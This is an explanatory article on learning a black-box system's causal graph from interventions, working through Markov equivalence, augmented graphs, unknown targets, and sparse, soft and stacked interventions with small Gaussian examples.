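# Learning the hidden causal graph of a black-box system from interventions

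## What is a hidden causal graph, and why does sampling alone not reveal it?

Causal discovery, or causal structure learning, is the task of working out from data which variables in a system influence which others. It grew out of the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) lists computer science, econometrics, epidemiology, philosophy and statistics among the fields that have since contributed to it.

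In a demanding version of the task, the system is a black box that returns samples of its variables but does not show how it produces them. Occasionally something disturbs the system, and the learner may not know which variable was disturbed. Genomics has many such cases. *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* (Squires, Wang and Uhler, 2019) notes that the gene-editing tool CRISPR cuts the genome at unknown sites besides the intended one. A biologist who uses it to knock out one gene may therefore change others without knowing it. The learner still needs disturbances, because undisturbed samples, however many there are, usually leave part of the causal graph undetermined.

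### The graph and its mechanisms

In *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, Judea Pearl (2009) describes a system of five variables: the season, whether it rains, whether a sprinkler is on, whether the pavement is wet, and whether the pavement is slippery. Suppose this system is a black box, and each query returns one row of values, such as summer, no rain, sprinkler on, wet, slippery. The rows have no time stamps and do not record what caused what.

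The causal graph of a system is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. Pearl's system has five arrows: season → rain, season → sprinkler, rain → wet, sprinkler → wet and wet → slippery. The parents of a variable are the variables whose arrows point at it, so wetness has two parents and the season has none. Whether an influence is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. The season affects slipperiness only through other variables in the graph, so no arrow joins the two. If the graph left out wetness, arrows would run straight from rain and sprinkler to slipperiness. The graph is also acyclic, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable.

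Behind each variable stands a mechanism, the rule that produces its value from the values of its parents. A structural causal model is the full set of these rules, one per variable:

X_i := f_i(parents of X_i, N_i)

The noise term N_i stands for every influence on X_i that the list leaves out, and the noise terms of different variables are independent of one another. In Pearl's version of the rule for wetness, the pavement is wet if it rains, the sprinkler is on, or some unlisted event such as a broken water pipe wets it, unless another unlisted circumstance, such as a plastic sheet, keeps it dry. The sign := marks an assignment, as in a computer program. A change on the right-hand side changes the left-hand side but never the reverse, so terms can't be moved across the sign as they can in an equation.

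Independent noise has a useful consequence, the Markov condition: once the values of a variable's parents are known, the other variables that it does not itself influence carry no further information about it. The joint distribution, which gives the probability of every possible row, therefore splits into one factor per mechanism:

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

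For a general system, the right-hand side is the product, over all variables, of P(X_i | parents of X_i). Even in this small case, the five mechanisms need only 17 numbers, while a plain table of the joint distribution needs 63 independent numbers, because four seasons and four true-or-false variables give 64 possible rows.

The chain rule of probability also lets us factorise the same joint distribution along any other ordering of the variables, such as one that starts with slipperiness and ends with the season. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) points out that only the factorisation that follows the arrows splits the distribution into the causal mechanisms. The learner's samples are not labelled to show which factorisation that is.

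### What samples settle and what they leave open

Samples give some information about the arrows through the independences between variables. Consider three variables, with the middle one adjacent to both others. In a chain, such as rain → wet → slippery, influence passes through the middle variable. In a fork, such as rain ← season → sprinkler, the middle variable is a common cause. In both cases, the outer variables depend on each other, but become independent once the middle variable's value is known. For example, rain makes a slippery pavement more likely, but if we already know the pavement is wet, knowing whether it rained doesn't help us predict whether it is slippery.

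A collider, such as rain → wet ← sprinkler, shows the opposite pattern. Within any one season, rain and the sprinkler are independent. They become dependent once we know the pavement is wet, because if it has not rained, the sprinkler is more likely to have been on.

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, explain why samples alone cannot distinguish a chain from a fork. The chain a → b → c has the mechanisms P(a), P(b | a) and P(c | b). The fork a ← b → c has P(b), P(a | b) and P(c | b). By Bayes' rule, P(a)P(b | a) = P(a, b) = P(b)P(a | b), so the mechanisms of either graph can be computed from those of the other. The same step gives the mechanisms of the reversed chain a ← b ← c. The collider a → b ← c needs P(b | a, c), which cannot be computed from the mechanisms of the other three graphs.

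Their theorem extends this to acyclic graphs of any size. The skeleton of a graph is the graph without its arrowheads. A v-structure is a collider whose two outer variables have no arrow between them. Two acyclic graphs imply the same conditional independences if and only if they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. Such graphs are Markov equivalent, and all the graphs equivalent to a given one form its Markov equivalence class. Frydenberg independently found the same criterion in 1990.

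The proof uses two facts about independence. First, two variables are adjacent exactly when no set of other variables makes them independent when conditioned on. Second, if a and b are both neighbours of c but not of each other, then c is a collider between them exactly when no set that includes c makes a and b independent. So a learner can search for a set that separates each pair, draw a line between the pair if there is none, and then point the lines from a and b into each collider c. Some of the remaining lines can then point only one way, because the other direction would create a cycle or a v-structure that the data rule out.

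On the pavement system, this procedure recovers all five lines. The v-structure at wetness fixes the directions rain → wet and sprinkler → wet. It also fixes wet → slippery, since an arrow from slipperiness to wetness would form a new v-structure with rain. The two lines at the season remain undirected, because the procedure only rules out both arrows pointing at the season. Three graphs are therefore possible: rain ← season → sprinkler, rain → season → sprinkler, and rain ← season ← sprinkler. A human reader knows from the meaning of the words that rain does not cause autumn. A learner that sees only columns labelled X1 to X5 cannot distinguish the three graphs, in Pearl's words, "without resorting to manipulative experimentation or temporal information".

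### Two graphs with one distribution

Two variables, A and B, are the easiest way to see how different causal graphs can produce the same joint distribution. Write N(m, v) for the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. In one black box, A causes B. A is pure noise that follows N(0, 1), and B is set to A plus noise, so B given A follows N(A, 1). In another black box, B causes A. B follows N(0, 2), and A given B follows N(B/2, 1/2). Squires and colleagues base one of their examples on this pair.

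The joint density in the first box is the product of its two mechanisms,

(1/2π) exp(−½ [a² + (b − a)²])

and in the second box it is

(1/2π) exp(−½ [b²/2 + 2(a − b/2)²]).

Both expressions expand to 2a² − 2ab + b², so the two boxes have the same joint distribution, in which A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Even a billion samples would give no evidence about which way the arrow points. A better test or a larger neural network would not help either, because the data from the two boxes do not differ. The boxes do differ under intervention. If someone sets A to a new value, B shifts in the first box but not in the second.

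A learner can sometimes identify a graph without any intervention by making restrictive assumptions about the mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples, linear mechanisms with non-Gaussian noise and most nonlinear mechanisms with additive noise. If the variables are discrete and the mechanisms arbitrary, or if the mechanisms are linear and the noise Gaussian, as in the A–B pair, the learner can identify only the graph's Markov equivalence class from independences alone.

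### How many graphs there are

Three variables allow 25 acyclic graphs (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012, *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*), which fall into 11 equivalence classes. One graph has no arrows and is alone in its class. Six have a single arrow and form three classes of two, each equivalent to the A–B problem. Twelve have two arrows. For each choice of middle variable, there is one collider, alone in its class, and a class of three that holds two chains and a fork. The last six have an arrow between every pair of variables and are all equivalent. Only the empty graph and the three colliders are alone in their classes. If the true graph is any of the other 21, even unlimited observation cannot distinguish it from the rest of its class.

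The number of possible graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. There are 543 acyclic graphs on four variables, 29,281 on five and about 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten. If M variables are in a fixed order and arrows can only go from earlier to later ones, each of the M(M − 1)/2 pairs may or may not have an arrow. That ordering alone allows 2 to the power M(M − 1)/2 graphs, and the exponent grows with the square of M. A learner can therefore score every candidate separately only in very small systems.

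Better algorithms and faster computers make a large space of graphs easier to search, but they don't shrink the equivalence class, which is a separate difficulty. When an arrow joins every pair of M variables, each ordering of the variables gives an equivalent graph, so the class contains M! graphs. That is 120 graphs for five variables and 3,628,800 for ten.

### The terms of the task

An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others as they were. Its targets are the variables whose mechanisms it changes. A hard intervention cuts the target off from its usual causes by fixing or randomising its value, as when someone switches the sprinkler on by hand and keeps it on whatever the season. A soft intervention changes the target's mechanism, but the target may still depend on its causes, as when someone reprograms the sprinkler's timer to run less often in summer.

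A graph, or a single arrow in it, is identifiable if the available distributions determine it uniquely, given unlimited samples. Identifiability therefore depends on which distributions are available. The arrow between A and B is not identifiable from the observational distribution, which holds when there is no intervention. It becomes identifiable with unlimited samples from interventions on single variables, an earlier result that Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2023) cite in *Neural Causal Structure Discovery from Interventions*.

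Most identifiability results need two background assumptions. One is faithfulness, which requires that no dependence or change implied by the graph cancels out by coincidence. Suppose X raises Y by 2 per unit, Y raises Z by 3 per unit, and X also lowers Z directly by 6 per unit. The indirect effect of X on Z is 2 × 3 = 6, which cancels the direct effect of −6, so X and Z are independent in the data. A learner that assumes faithfulness will report X → Y ← Z, which omits the arrow from X to Z and reverses the one from Y to Z. In linear systems, the coefficients that cancel exactly form a set of measure zero, so randomly drawn coefficients would practically never cancel. This is a good reason to assume faithfulness, but a weaker one with finite data, where a near-cancellation can look just like an exact one.

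The other assumption is causal sufficiency, meaning that no unmeasured variable influences two or more measured ones. The assumption fails in the pavement system if the season is unmeasured. Rain and the sprinkler are then dependent, and no measured variable explains the dependence, so a learner that assumes sufficiency draws a false line between them. With that line in place, the collider at wetness is no longer a v-structure, and observation can't determine the direction of any line in the graph, including the three it had determined before.

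Researchers commonly score a learned graph against the true one using the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edges that are missing, extra or reversed. A learner that found Pearl's graph but reversed season → rain and left out wet → slippery would have an SHD of 2, and a perfect reconstruction has an SHD of 0. Computing the SHD requires the true graph, so it suits simulations and benchmarks best. It also counts all reversals equally. A learner with only observational samples of the A–B pair has to guess the arrow's direction, and a wrong guess adds 1 to the SHD even though no amount of observation could have prevented it.

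*Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions* (Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues, 2019) describes a black box containing a structural causal model of M variables, which a learner can query for samples. Interventions on the box begin and later end, possibly with no outside sign of which variable they target. The learner chooses neither the target nor the kind of change, and works under further assumptions about how many mechanisms a change may affect and how long it lasts. From samples drawn before and during the interventions, the learner has to fill in an M × M table, with a 1 in row i and column j if X_j is a parent of X_i and a 0 otherwise.

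## How does an intervention reveal which variable drives which?

An intervention changes the mechanism of its target and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Equivalent graphs split the same distribution into different mechanisms, so under each graph a different part of the distribution should stay the same during the intervention. A learner with samples from before and during the intervention can check which part stayed the same. In this section, the learner knows the target.

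### The invariance of mechanisms

Suppose someone reprograms the sprinkler's timer in Pearl's pavement system, so that it runs more often in spring. The joint distribution becomes

P′(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P′(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

The prime marks the only factor that differs from before. The pavement is now wet more often in spring, but the rule that makes it wet is the same. For an intervention with any set of targets, the new distribution is

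P′(X_1, …, X_M) = [product over the targets of P′(X_i | parents of X_i)] × [product over all other variables of P(X_j | parents of X_j)]

*Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (Yang, Katcoff and Uhler, 2018) defines an intervention by this formula. In a hard intervention, a target's new mechanism does not depend on the target's parents.

The constancy of the unprimed factors is called invariance, modularity or autonomy, and the idea comes from economics. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* traces it to early work by Trygve Haavelmo and to Herbert Simon's criterion that the true causal order is the one that stays invariant under the right sort of intervention. The same paper gives the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations' altitudes are distributed differently in the two countries, but the temperature at a given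 altitude is nearly the same in both because the physics is the same. The altitude at a given temperature is less stable because it depends on how many high and low stations each country has.

Invariance is an assumption about the system and does not follow from probability theory. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) adds that a mechanism is invariant only under certain changes. The mechanisms of a child's brain, for instance, change as the child develops. A learner that compared recordings made years apart could mistake this development for the effect of an intervention.

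### The A–B pair under intervention

The A–B pair, whose two boxes have the same joint distribution, shows how invariance breaks a tie that observation can't.

Suppose A causes B, so that B equals A plus noise of variance 1, and someone raises the variance of A from 1 to 4. The variance of B rises to 4 + 1 = 5, and the covariance rises to 4, since it equals the variance of A. To describe these samples with B as the cause, we need the distribution of A given B. The slope of A on B is the covariance divided by the variance of B, or 4/5, and the remaining variance is 4 − 4²/5 = 4/5.

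Suppose someone leaves A alone and raises the variance of B's noise from 1 to 4. The variance of B is again 5, but the covariance stays at 1. The slope of A given B is therefore 1/5, and the variance left over is 1 − 1/5 = 4/5.

| Distribution | Before | A's variance raised to 4 | B's noise variance raised to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | N(0, 1) | N(0, 4) | N(0, 1) |
| B given A | N(A, 1) | N(A, 1) | N(A, 4) |
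| B | N(0, 2) | N(0, 5) | N(0, 5) |
| A given B | N(B/2, 1/2) | N(4B/5, 4/5) | N(B/5, 4/5) |

If A causes B, the mechanisms are the distribution of A and the distribution of B given A, and each intervention changes only one of them. Explaining the same data with B causing A would require each intervention to change both the distribution of B and the distribution of A given B.

Because the learner knows which variable was intervened on, a single change that B → A rules out is enough to reject it. If B caused A, intervening on A would not change the distribution of B, but the variance of B rose from 2 to 5. Intervening on B would not change the mechanism that produces A from B, but the slope of A on B fell from 1/2 to 1/5.

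The economist Kevin Hoover used this asymmetry in 1990 to look for the direction of influence between variables such as employment and the money supply. His interventions were events such as tax reforms and labour disputes rather than experiments. The method cannot determine the direction if a single event disturbs both variables. If one intervention had raised both variances, both mechanisms would have changed under either graph.

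### From two variables to many

In *Causal Discovery from Changes*, Tian and Pearl (2001) extended Hoover's idea to systems with any number of variables. They considered changes to one mechanism at a time and proved that two graphs remain indistinguishable after such a change exactly when they have the same skeleton, the same v-structures and the same parents for the changed variable. After a series of changes, two graphs remain indistinguishable only if they have the same parents for every variable whose mechanism changed.

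The proof rests on a cancellation. If we divide the joint density during the intervention by the joint density before it, every unchanged mechanism appears in both and drops out. What remains is

P′(target | its parents) / P(target | its parents)

which can depend only on the target and its parents. In the A–B pair, the ratio is ½ exp(3a²/8) when A is the target. It does not involve b, in keeping with A having no parents. When B is the target, the ratio is ½ exp(3(b − a)²/8), which involves both variables, so A must be a parent of B.

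Tian and Pearl also describe a cruder test of one variable at a time. A variable's descendants are all the variables we can reach from it by following arrows. An intervention on X can shift only the distributions of X and its descendants, so any other variable that shifts is a descendant of X. The learner concludes that a variable that does not shift is not a descendant, assuming that an intervention shifts every descendant at least a little.

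Shifts alone do not show whether one variable influences another directly or indirectly. In the chain A → B → C, disturbing A shifts B and C, and disturbing B shifts C. The same shifts occur if there is also a direct arrow from A to C. To tell the two graphs apart, the learner must also test whether A and C are independent given B, which is true only in the chain.

Hauser and Bühlmann (2012), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, allow an intervention to have several targets but consider only hard interventions. For each experiment, they remove the arrows into the targets from the causal graph to get a cut graph. Two causal graphs are equivalent exactly when their cut graphs have the same skeleton and v-structures in every experiment.

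This result requires that, for each variable, at least one experiment does not target it. Suppose a learner's only samples of A and B come from a hard intervention on A. The intervention removes any influence of B on A, so the learner can't distinguish B → A from a graph with no arrow. Observational samples always meet the requirement because they have no targets.

### The augmented graph

A soft intervention may leave every arrow in place. Yang and colleagues represent both kinds of intervention with an augmented graph, which is the causal graph plus one extra vertex for each intervention. Each extra vertex has an arrow to each of its intervention's targets, and no arrows point to the extra vertices. According to *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025), the construction goes back to papers by Newey and Powell in 2003 and Korb and colleagues in 2004.

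The extra vertex can be thought of as a label. Suppose a learner pools the samples from before and during an intervention and adds a column Z that is 0 for rows from before and 1 for rows from during. The distribution of C given B is the same in both sets of samples exactly when C is independent of Z given B in the pooled table. The learner can therefore check for a change using the same kind of conditional independence test that it uses for the rest of the graph. Chains, forks and colliders that include Z follow the usual rules.

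By the main theorem of Yang and colleagues, two causal graphs are in the same interventional equivalence class exactly when their augmented graphs have the same skeleton and v-structures. This is Verma and Pearl's criterion for observational data, applied to a larger graph. The theorem applies when the learner has both observational and interventional samples, and the class is the same whether the interventions are hard or soft.

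If the augmented graphs have the same skeleton and v-structures, they imply the same independences and invariances, so no data can distinguish the causal graphs.

For the other direction, suppose the two causal graphs are observationally equivalent but their augmented graphs have different v-structures. Then some intervention must target a variable j but not its neighbour k, where one graph has k → j and the other has j → k. In the graph with j → k, j is a parent of k, and the intervention does not change the distribution of k given its parents. In the graph with k → j, j is a collider between Z and k. Conditioning on j makes Z and k dependent, so the distribution of k given those same variables can change. This is why the slope in the A–B pair changes from 1/2 to 1/5 when B is the target.

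An intervention therefore determines the direction of every edge that has exactly one end among its targets, a rule Hauser and Bühlmann had already proved for hard interventions. If the intervention targets j but not i, the arrow i → j creates the v-structure Z → j ← i, and the arrow j → i does not. If it targets both i and j, Z has arrows to both, so neither direction creates a v-structure with Z.

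The theorem needs observational samples. Yang and colleagues give the example of a graph 1 → 2 with one soft intervention on each variable and no observational data. The reversed graph 2 → 1 can always reproduce both distributions, because each of its mechanisms has to keep its original form in only one of the two experiments. The learner therefore has no second experiment in which to check that the mechanism stayed the same. When observational samples are missing, Yang and colleagues extend the criterion by treating each interventional dataset in turn as if it were the observational one.

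### A chain of three variables

If the true graph is A → B → C, observation alone leaves three candidates: this chain, the fork A ← B → C and the reversed chain A ← B ← C. The table lists the v-structures in each candidate's augmented graph after an intervention on one variable.

| Target | A → B → C | A ← B → C | A ← B ← C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | Z → A ← B | Z → A ← B |
| B | Z → B ← A | none | Z → B ← C |
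| C | Z → C ← B | Z → C ← B | none |

An intervention cannot distinguish candidates that have the same entry in its row. Intervening on A is therefore enough to identify the true chain. It directly determines only A → B, because the other edge does not involve A. That edge must be B → C, since C → B would create the v-structure A → B ← C, which the observational samples have already ruled out.

An intervention on C reveals less. It establishes B → C, which rules out the reversed chain, but it leaves the edge between A and B undirected. The chain and the fork differ only in how they factor the joint distribution of A and B, and intervening on C does not change that distribution.

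For example, let A have variance 1, and let B and C each add noise of variance 1 to the variable before them, so the variances are 1, 2 and 3. Raising A's variance to 4 changes them to 4, 5 and 6. This rules out the fork, where an intervention on A cannot affect B, and the reversed chain, where it cannot affect B or C. Raising the variance of C's noise to 4 instead gives variances of 1, 2 and 6. In the distribution of B given C, the slope falls from 2/3 to 1/3 and the variance rises from 2/3 to 4/3. This rules out the reversed chain, where an intervention on C would leave that distribution unchanged. The fork still fits, because the joint distribution of A and B has not changed.

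How much an intervention reveals also depends on the true graph. If the fork had been the true graph, an intervention on A would have left two candidates. The pavement system is an example, with the season in the middle. Reprogramming the sprinkler's timer establishes season → sprinkler, but the arrow between season and rain could still point either way, so the learner would need another intervention on the rain or the season.

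Hauser and Bühlmann work out the general case of a chain of p variables. Observation leaves p candidate graphs, one for each variable that could be the source from which all the arrows lead away. Intervening on a variable shows whether it is the source and, if not, which side of it the source is on. If the source is the first of ten variables, intervening on the first determines all nine arrows, while intervening on the tenth determines only the arrow next to it and leaves nine candidates.

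### Targeting every variable once

Observational samples and one intervention on each variable by itself are enough to identify a single graph. *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* (Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2020) derives this from the theorem of Yang and colleagues. All graphs in the equivalence class have the same skeleton, so they can differ only in the directions of their arrows. For any arrow i → j, the intervention on j creates the v-structure Z → j ← i, where Z represents the intervention. Reversing the arrow would destroy this v-structure, so no other graph is in the class. Fewer interventions often suffice, because any intervention that targets exactly one end of an edge determines the edge's direction.

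A learner that knows the targets is guaranteed to recover this graph from data under several assumptions. The guarantee assumes unlimited samples and a system that is acyclic and causally sufficient. Brouillard and colleagues also require densities that are positive everywhere, which ensures that every conditional distribution exists. They extend faithfulness to interventions by requiring that a conditional distribution change whenever the augmented graph permits an intervention to change it.

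This last assumption can fail by coincidence. Suppose A takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and causes B to occur with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 respectively. Someone then intervenes to set A to 1 with probability 1/2, and to 0 or 2 with probability 1/4 each. B occurred half of the time before the intervention and still does. If B caused A, an intervention on A would also leave the distribution of B unchanged, so the learner cannot reject B → A. It would need a different intervention on A, or one on B, to find the direction.

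Invariance helps when samples are finite, because data from an intervention also carry information about all the mechanisms that the intervention didn't change. *Jointly interventional and observational data* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2013) fits a single linear Gaussian model to the data from all the experiments together. Its method can use experiments that contribute only one data point each.

Researchers have since relaxed some of the assumptions about the graph. *Distributional Invariances and Interventional Markov Equivalence for Mixed Graph Models* (Solus, 2020) extends the theorem to systems with unmeasured common causes, and *SCOUT* (2026) uses augmented graphs for systems with cycles.

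Selecting subjects before the intervention is a less obvious danger. *When Selection Meets Intervention* gives the example of a clinical study of blood glucose and hearing, neither of which affects the other. Both contribute to Alzheimer's disease, and the study enrols only patients who have it. The two variables are dependent among these patients, because someone with a low value of one must have a high value of the other to qualify.

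The doctors then lower the patients' blood glucose. Hearing does not change, but the distribution of hearing given glucose does, because the treatment breaks the link that selection had created. An augmented graph with an arrow from hearing to glucose fits both facts, so a standard algorithm would report that hearing drives blood glucose. The paper fixes this with a larger graph that also includes the affected variables' values before the treatment, because those values determined who entered the study.

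## What do the sparse, soft and non-stacking assumptions do?

So far the learner has known the target of every intervention. In the black-box task it may not know the target, but Ke and colleagues make the task easier in other ways. Their 2019 paper sets six conditions on the data and the interventions.

| Condition | Reason given | What needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete data: every variable takes one of a fixed set of categories | None | Only their algorithm |
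| Full observation: every sample has a value for every variable | None | Most identifiability theorems |
| Sparse interventions: each has a single target | No single agent could plausibly coordinate changes to many mechanisms | Their algorithm; the theorems need less |
| Soft interventions: the target need not take a fixed value | They include hard interventions and are often easier to carry out | Nothing; the condition admits more cases |
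| No stacking: each intervention ends fully before the next begins | A long series would otherwise carry the box away from its undisturbed state | Their algorithm; other learners can sometimes do without |
| No control: the learner chooses neither the target nor the kind of change | Other agents often cause real interventions | Nothing; choosing would make the task easier |

Discrete data suit Structure Discovery from Interventions (SDI) because its neural networks output a probability for each category, but the theory doesn't require discrete data. Varıcı, Shanmugam and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Intervention Target Estimation in Linear Models*, name this restriction as a limitation of SDI and find unknown intervention targets in linear systems with continuous variables. Sorting continuous measurements into categories so that SDI can use them is risky. In the chain A → B → C, A and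 C are independent given the exact value of B. If the learner knows only that B is "high", A still carries information about how high B is, and therefore about C, so the learner may add a false arrow between A and C.

The lack of control over targets mainly slows learning. Ke and colleagues draw each target uniformly at random in their experiments. A learner that could choose its targets would cover ten variables in ten interventions, while random draws take about 29 on average. If some variables are never disturbed, the learner may never determine the direction of the edges between them.

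### One target or several

An intervention that targets both ends of an edge can't determine the edge's direction, because neither direction creates a v-structure with the extra vertex Z in the augmented graph. For example, a single intervention on both A and B might raise the variance of A and the variance of B's noise from 1 to 4.

The variance of B is now 8 and the covariance is 4. If A is the cause, A changes from N(0, 1) to N(0, 4), and B given A changes from N(A, 1) to N(A, 4). If B is the cause, B changes from N(0, 2) to N(0, 8), and A given B changes from N(B/2, 1/2) to N(B/2, 2). Under either graph, both mechanisms change and their noise variances quadruple.

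*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) proves the general result for two variables, assuming faithfulness. If only one mechanism of the true graph changes, both mechanisms of the reversed graph change, so the learner can choose the graph with fewer changes. If both mechanisms of the true graph change, both graphs have the same number of changes.

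In a larger graph, the loss affects only edges with both ends among the targets. Yang and colleagues give a three-variable example in which one intervention targets the first variable and another targets the second and third together. These interventions distinguish the chain A → B → C from the fork A ← B → C and the reversed chain A ← B ← C. The fork and the reversed chain remain equivalent because they differ only in the edge between B and C, and the second intervention targets both ends of that edge.

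Ke and colleagues' reason for expecting single targets is only partly convincing, because an intervention can have side effects without any coordination. *Bayesian Causal Discovery from Unknown General Interventions* (Mascaro and Castelletti, 2023) describes a policy that admits only vehicles with particulate filters to part of a city. The policy reduces traffic and also changes how much a given amount of traffic pollutes the air. Traffic influences air quality, so the policy targets the variables at both ends of an edge.

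Several targets can also make an experiment more informative. Eberhardt and colleagues consider experiments that randomise K of N variables. Such an experiment tests the direction of influence for the K(N − K) pairs with exactly one randomised variable, but gives no information about the K(K − 1)/2 pairs in which both are randomised. With ten variables, randomising one tests 9 pairs and leaves no pair with both variables randomised. Randomising five tests 25 pairs but gives no information about 10 others, which other experiments must then cover. A learner that chooses its targets can plan those experiments. Without that control, covering the 10 pairs depends on whether later interventions happen to randomise only one variable in each.

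When targets vary at random, Perry and colleagues bound the number of datasets that a learner needs. Suppose each mechanism differs between any two datasets with probability ρ, and C graphs are in the Markov equivalence class. By comparing n datasets in pairs, a learner with perfect tests identifies the graph with probability at least

1 − C × (1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^(n/2)

for even n. If three variables all have arrows between them, C is 6. To guarantee a 95% chance of success, the learner needs 34 datasets when ρ is 1/2 and 102 when ρ is 9/10. It also needs 102 when ρ is 1/10, because most comparisons then reveal no change in a given mechanism.

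A stronger assumption about the kind of change can replace sparsity. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Gaussian Structural Causal Models under Unknown Interventions* (Gamella, Taeb and colleagues, 2022) studies linear Gaussian systems in which interventions change the noise but never the coefficients. Suppose A causes B with coefficient 1, and an intervention raises the variance of A from 1 to 4 and the variance of B's noise from 1 to 9. The slope of B on A is still 1, but the slope of A on B falls from 1/2 to 4/13. Only the model A → B keeps its coefficient fixed, so the direction is identifiable even though the intervention targets both variables.

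The two variances must change by different factors. When both quadrupled, the slope of A on B stayed at 1/2, so the learner could learn nothing from that intervention. Factors drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never be equal. Given faithfulness and a technical condition that Gamella and colleagues conjecture always holds, a single intervention on every variable would then identify the whole graph. But the learner must be sure that the coefficients did not change, and the particulate filters would change one of them.

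Perry and colleagues concede that sparsity is hard to verify. They also note that with finite data, only detectable changes matter. An intervention with one strong effect and many faint side effects may therefore work like a sparse one.

### Soft and hard interventions

We can write many soft interventions as a mixture of the target's old mechanism and a distribution Q that ignores its parents:

P′(target | parents) = (1 − s) × P(target | parents) + s × Q(target)

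If s is 0, nothing has changed. If s is 1, the target no longer depends on its parents, and the intervention is hard. Hard interventions are therefore a limiting case of soft ones. Gene deletion can be a soft intervention because, as Yang and colleagues note, it may not succeed in every cell. If it succeeds in 70% of the cells, s is 0.7. The gene is inactive in those cells whatever its regulators do, and the old mechanism still operates in the other 30%.

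The theorem of Yang and colleagues requires densities that are positive everywhere, which excludes an intervention that fixes the target at one exact value. The theorem covers this case only as the limit of ever narrower distributions around that value.

Soft interventions in this sense can weaken or remove the influence of the target's parents, but they can't add new parents. Mascaro and Castelletti consider a policy that limits the number of cars according to the air quality at the start of the week. While the policy is in force, the graph has a new arrow from initial air quality to traffic. Interventions by other agents often add parents in this way, because people respond to what they observe, but the conditions of Ke and colleagues exclude such interventions.

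Hard interventions hide the arrows into their target. Suppose A causes B, and a hard intervention replaces B with random values from N(0, 5). A and B are then independent, as they would be if no arrow joined them. If a soft intervention instead raises the variance of B's noise to 4, B also has variance 5, but its correlation with A falls only from 0.71 to 0.45. The slope of B on A remains 1, so these samples still provide evidence about the arrow.

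The difference between hard and soft interventions matters most when the learner has few or no observational samples. He and Geng (2016), in *Causal Network Learning from Multiple Interventions of Unknown Manipulated Targets*, propose learning a separate graph from each experiment and merging the results. If every experiment cuts the same arrow, the merged graph lacks it. With unlimited observational samples, the learner already knows which pairs of variables are adjacent, and hard and soft interventions on the same targets narrow the graph to the same equivalence class.

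A hard intervention can reveal more than a soft one if the learner knows it is hard. Without observational data, a hard intervention on A and another on B can determine the direction of the arrow between them, but two soft interventions cannot. If A causes B, the variables are dependent when someone randomises A and independent when someone randomises B. If B causes A, the pattern is reversed.

Soft interventions have practical advantages. Varıcı and colleagues point out that chemicals added to a cell do not set its variables to specific values, and that engineers can modify parts of an advertising system without removing the influences on them. Ke and colleagues add that varied soft interventions make lasting violations of faithfulness unlikely. In the earlier example of cancelling effects, an intervention that raises the effect of X on Y from 2 to 3 gives X a total effect on Z of 3 × 3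 − 6 = 3, so the dependence between X and Z appears.

However, a soft intervention may be too weak to detect. According to Yang and colleagues, RNA interference, which suppresses genes, and CRISPR-based gene activation often have only modest effects. Suppose an intervention raises the variance of B's noise from 1 to 1.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, a learner needs about 3,500 samples from before the intervention and another 3,500 from during it. If the variance rises to 4, fewer than 20 of each are enough. In the simulations of Ke and colleagues, each intervention replaces the target's whole mechanism with a new random one, so the simulations do not focus on faint changes.

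### Stacking and retraction

An intervention stacks on an earlier one if it begins before the earlier one has ended. Suppose A causes B, and someone raises the variance of A from 1 to 4 and leaves it there. Later, someone raises the variance of B's noise from 1 to 4. The system passes through three states, starting with neither intervention, then with only the first, and then with both.

| Distribution | Baseline | A altered | A and B altered |
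|---|---|---|---|
| A | N(0, 1) | N(0, 4) | N(0, 4) |
| B given A | N(A, 1) | N(A, 1) | N(A, 4) |
| B | N(0, 2) | N(0, 5) | N(0, 8) |
| A given B | N(B/2, 1/2) | N(4B/5, 4/5) | N(B/2, 2) |

The final state is the same one that a single intervention on both variables produced above. Two mechanisms differ between it and the baseline whichever way the arrow points, so comparing these two states does not reveal the direction. Comparing the middle and final states does, because only the distribution of B given A differs between them if A causes B, whereas both the distribution of B and the distribution of A given B would have had to change if B caused A.

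If A's variance had gone back to 1 before the change to B, the system after the second intervention would also have differed from the baseline in only one mechanism. When interventions stack, k mechanisms differ from the baseline after interventions on k different variables, and all M mechanisms differ after interventions on all M variables.

Retraction thus keeps each intervention sparse relative to the baseline. It also keeps the baseline available, which SDI needs because it returns to undisturbed samples in every round of training. Other learners can collect more baseline samples between interventions, which makes their point of comparison more precise. In a stacked series, each intervention is compared with the previous state, which may have lasted only briefly.

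A learner can compare successive states instead of relying on retraction, but it must know when each change happens so that it does not mix samples from two states. Each state must also last long enough to provide sufficient samples, and only one mechanism may change at a time. The previous state then takes the place of the observational distribution in the theorem of Yang and colleagues.

The learner must also use the fact that, in a stacked series, A stays altered in the same way when B is changed, so B is the only new target in the step from the middle state to the final one. When Yang and colleagues treat one interventional dataset as the baseline for another, they count the targets of both as changed, because two separate interventions on A could have different effects. Under that rule, both A and B would be targets in this step, and the learner could not determine the direction.

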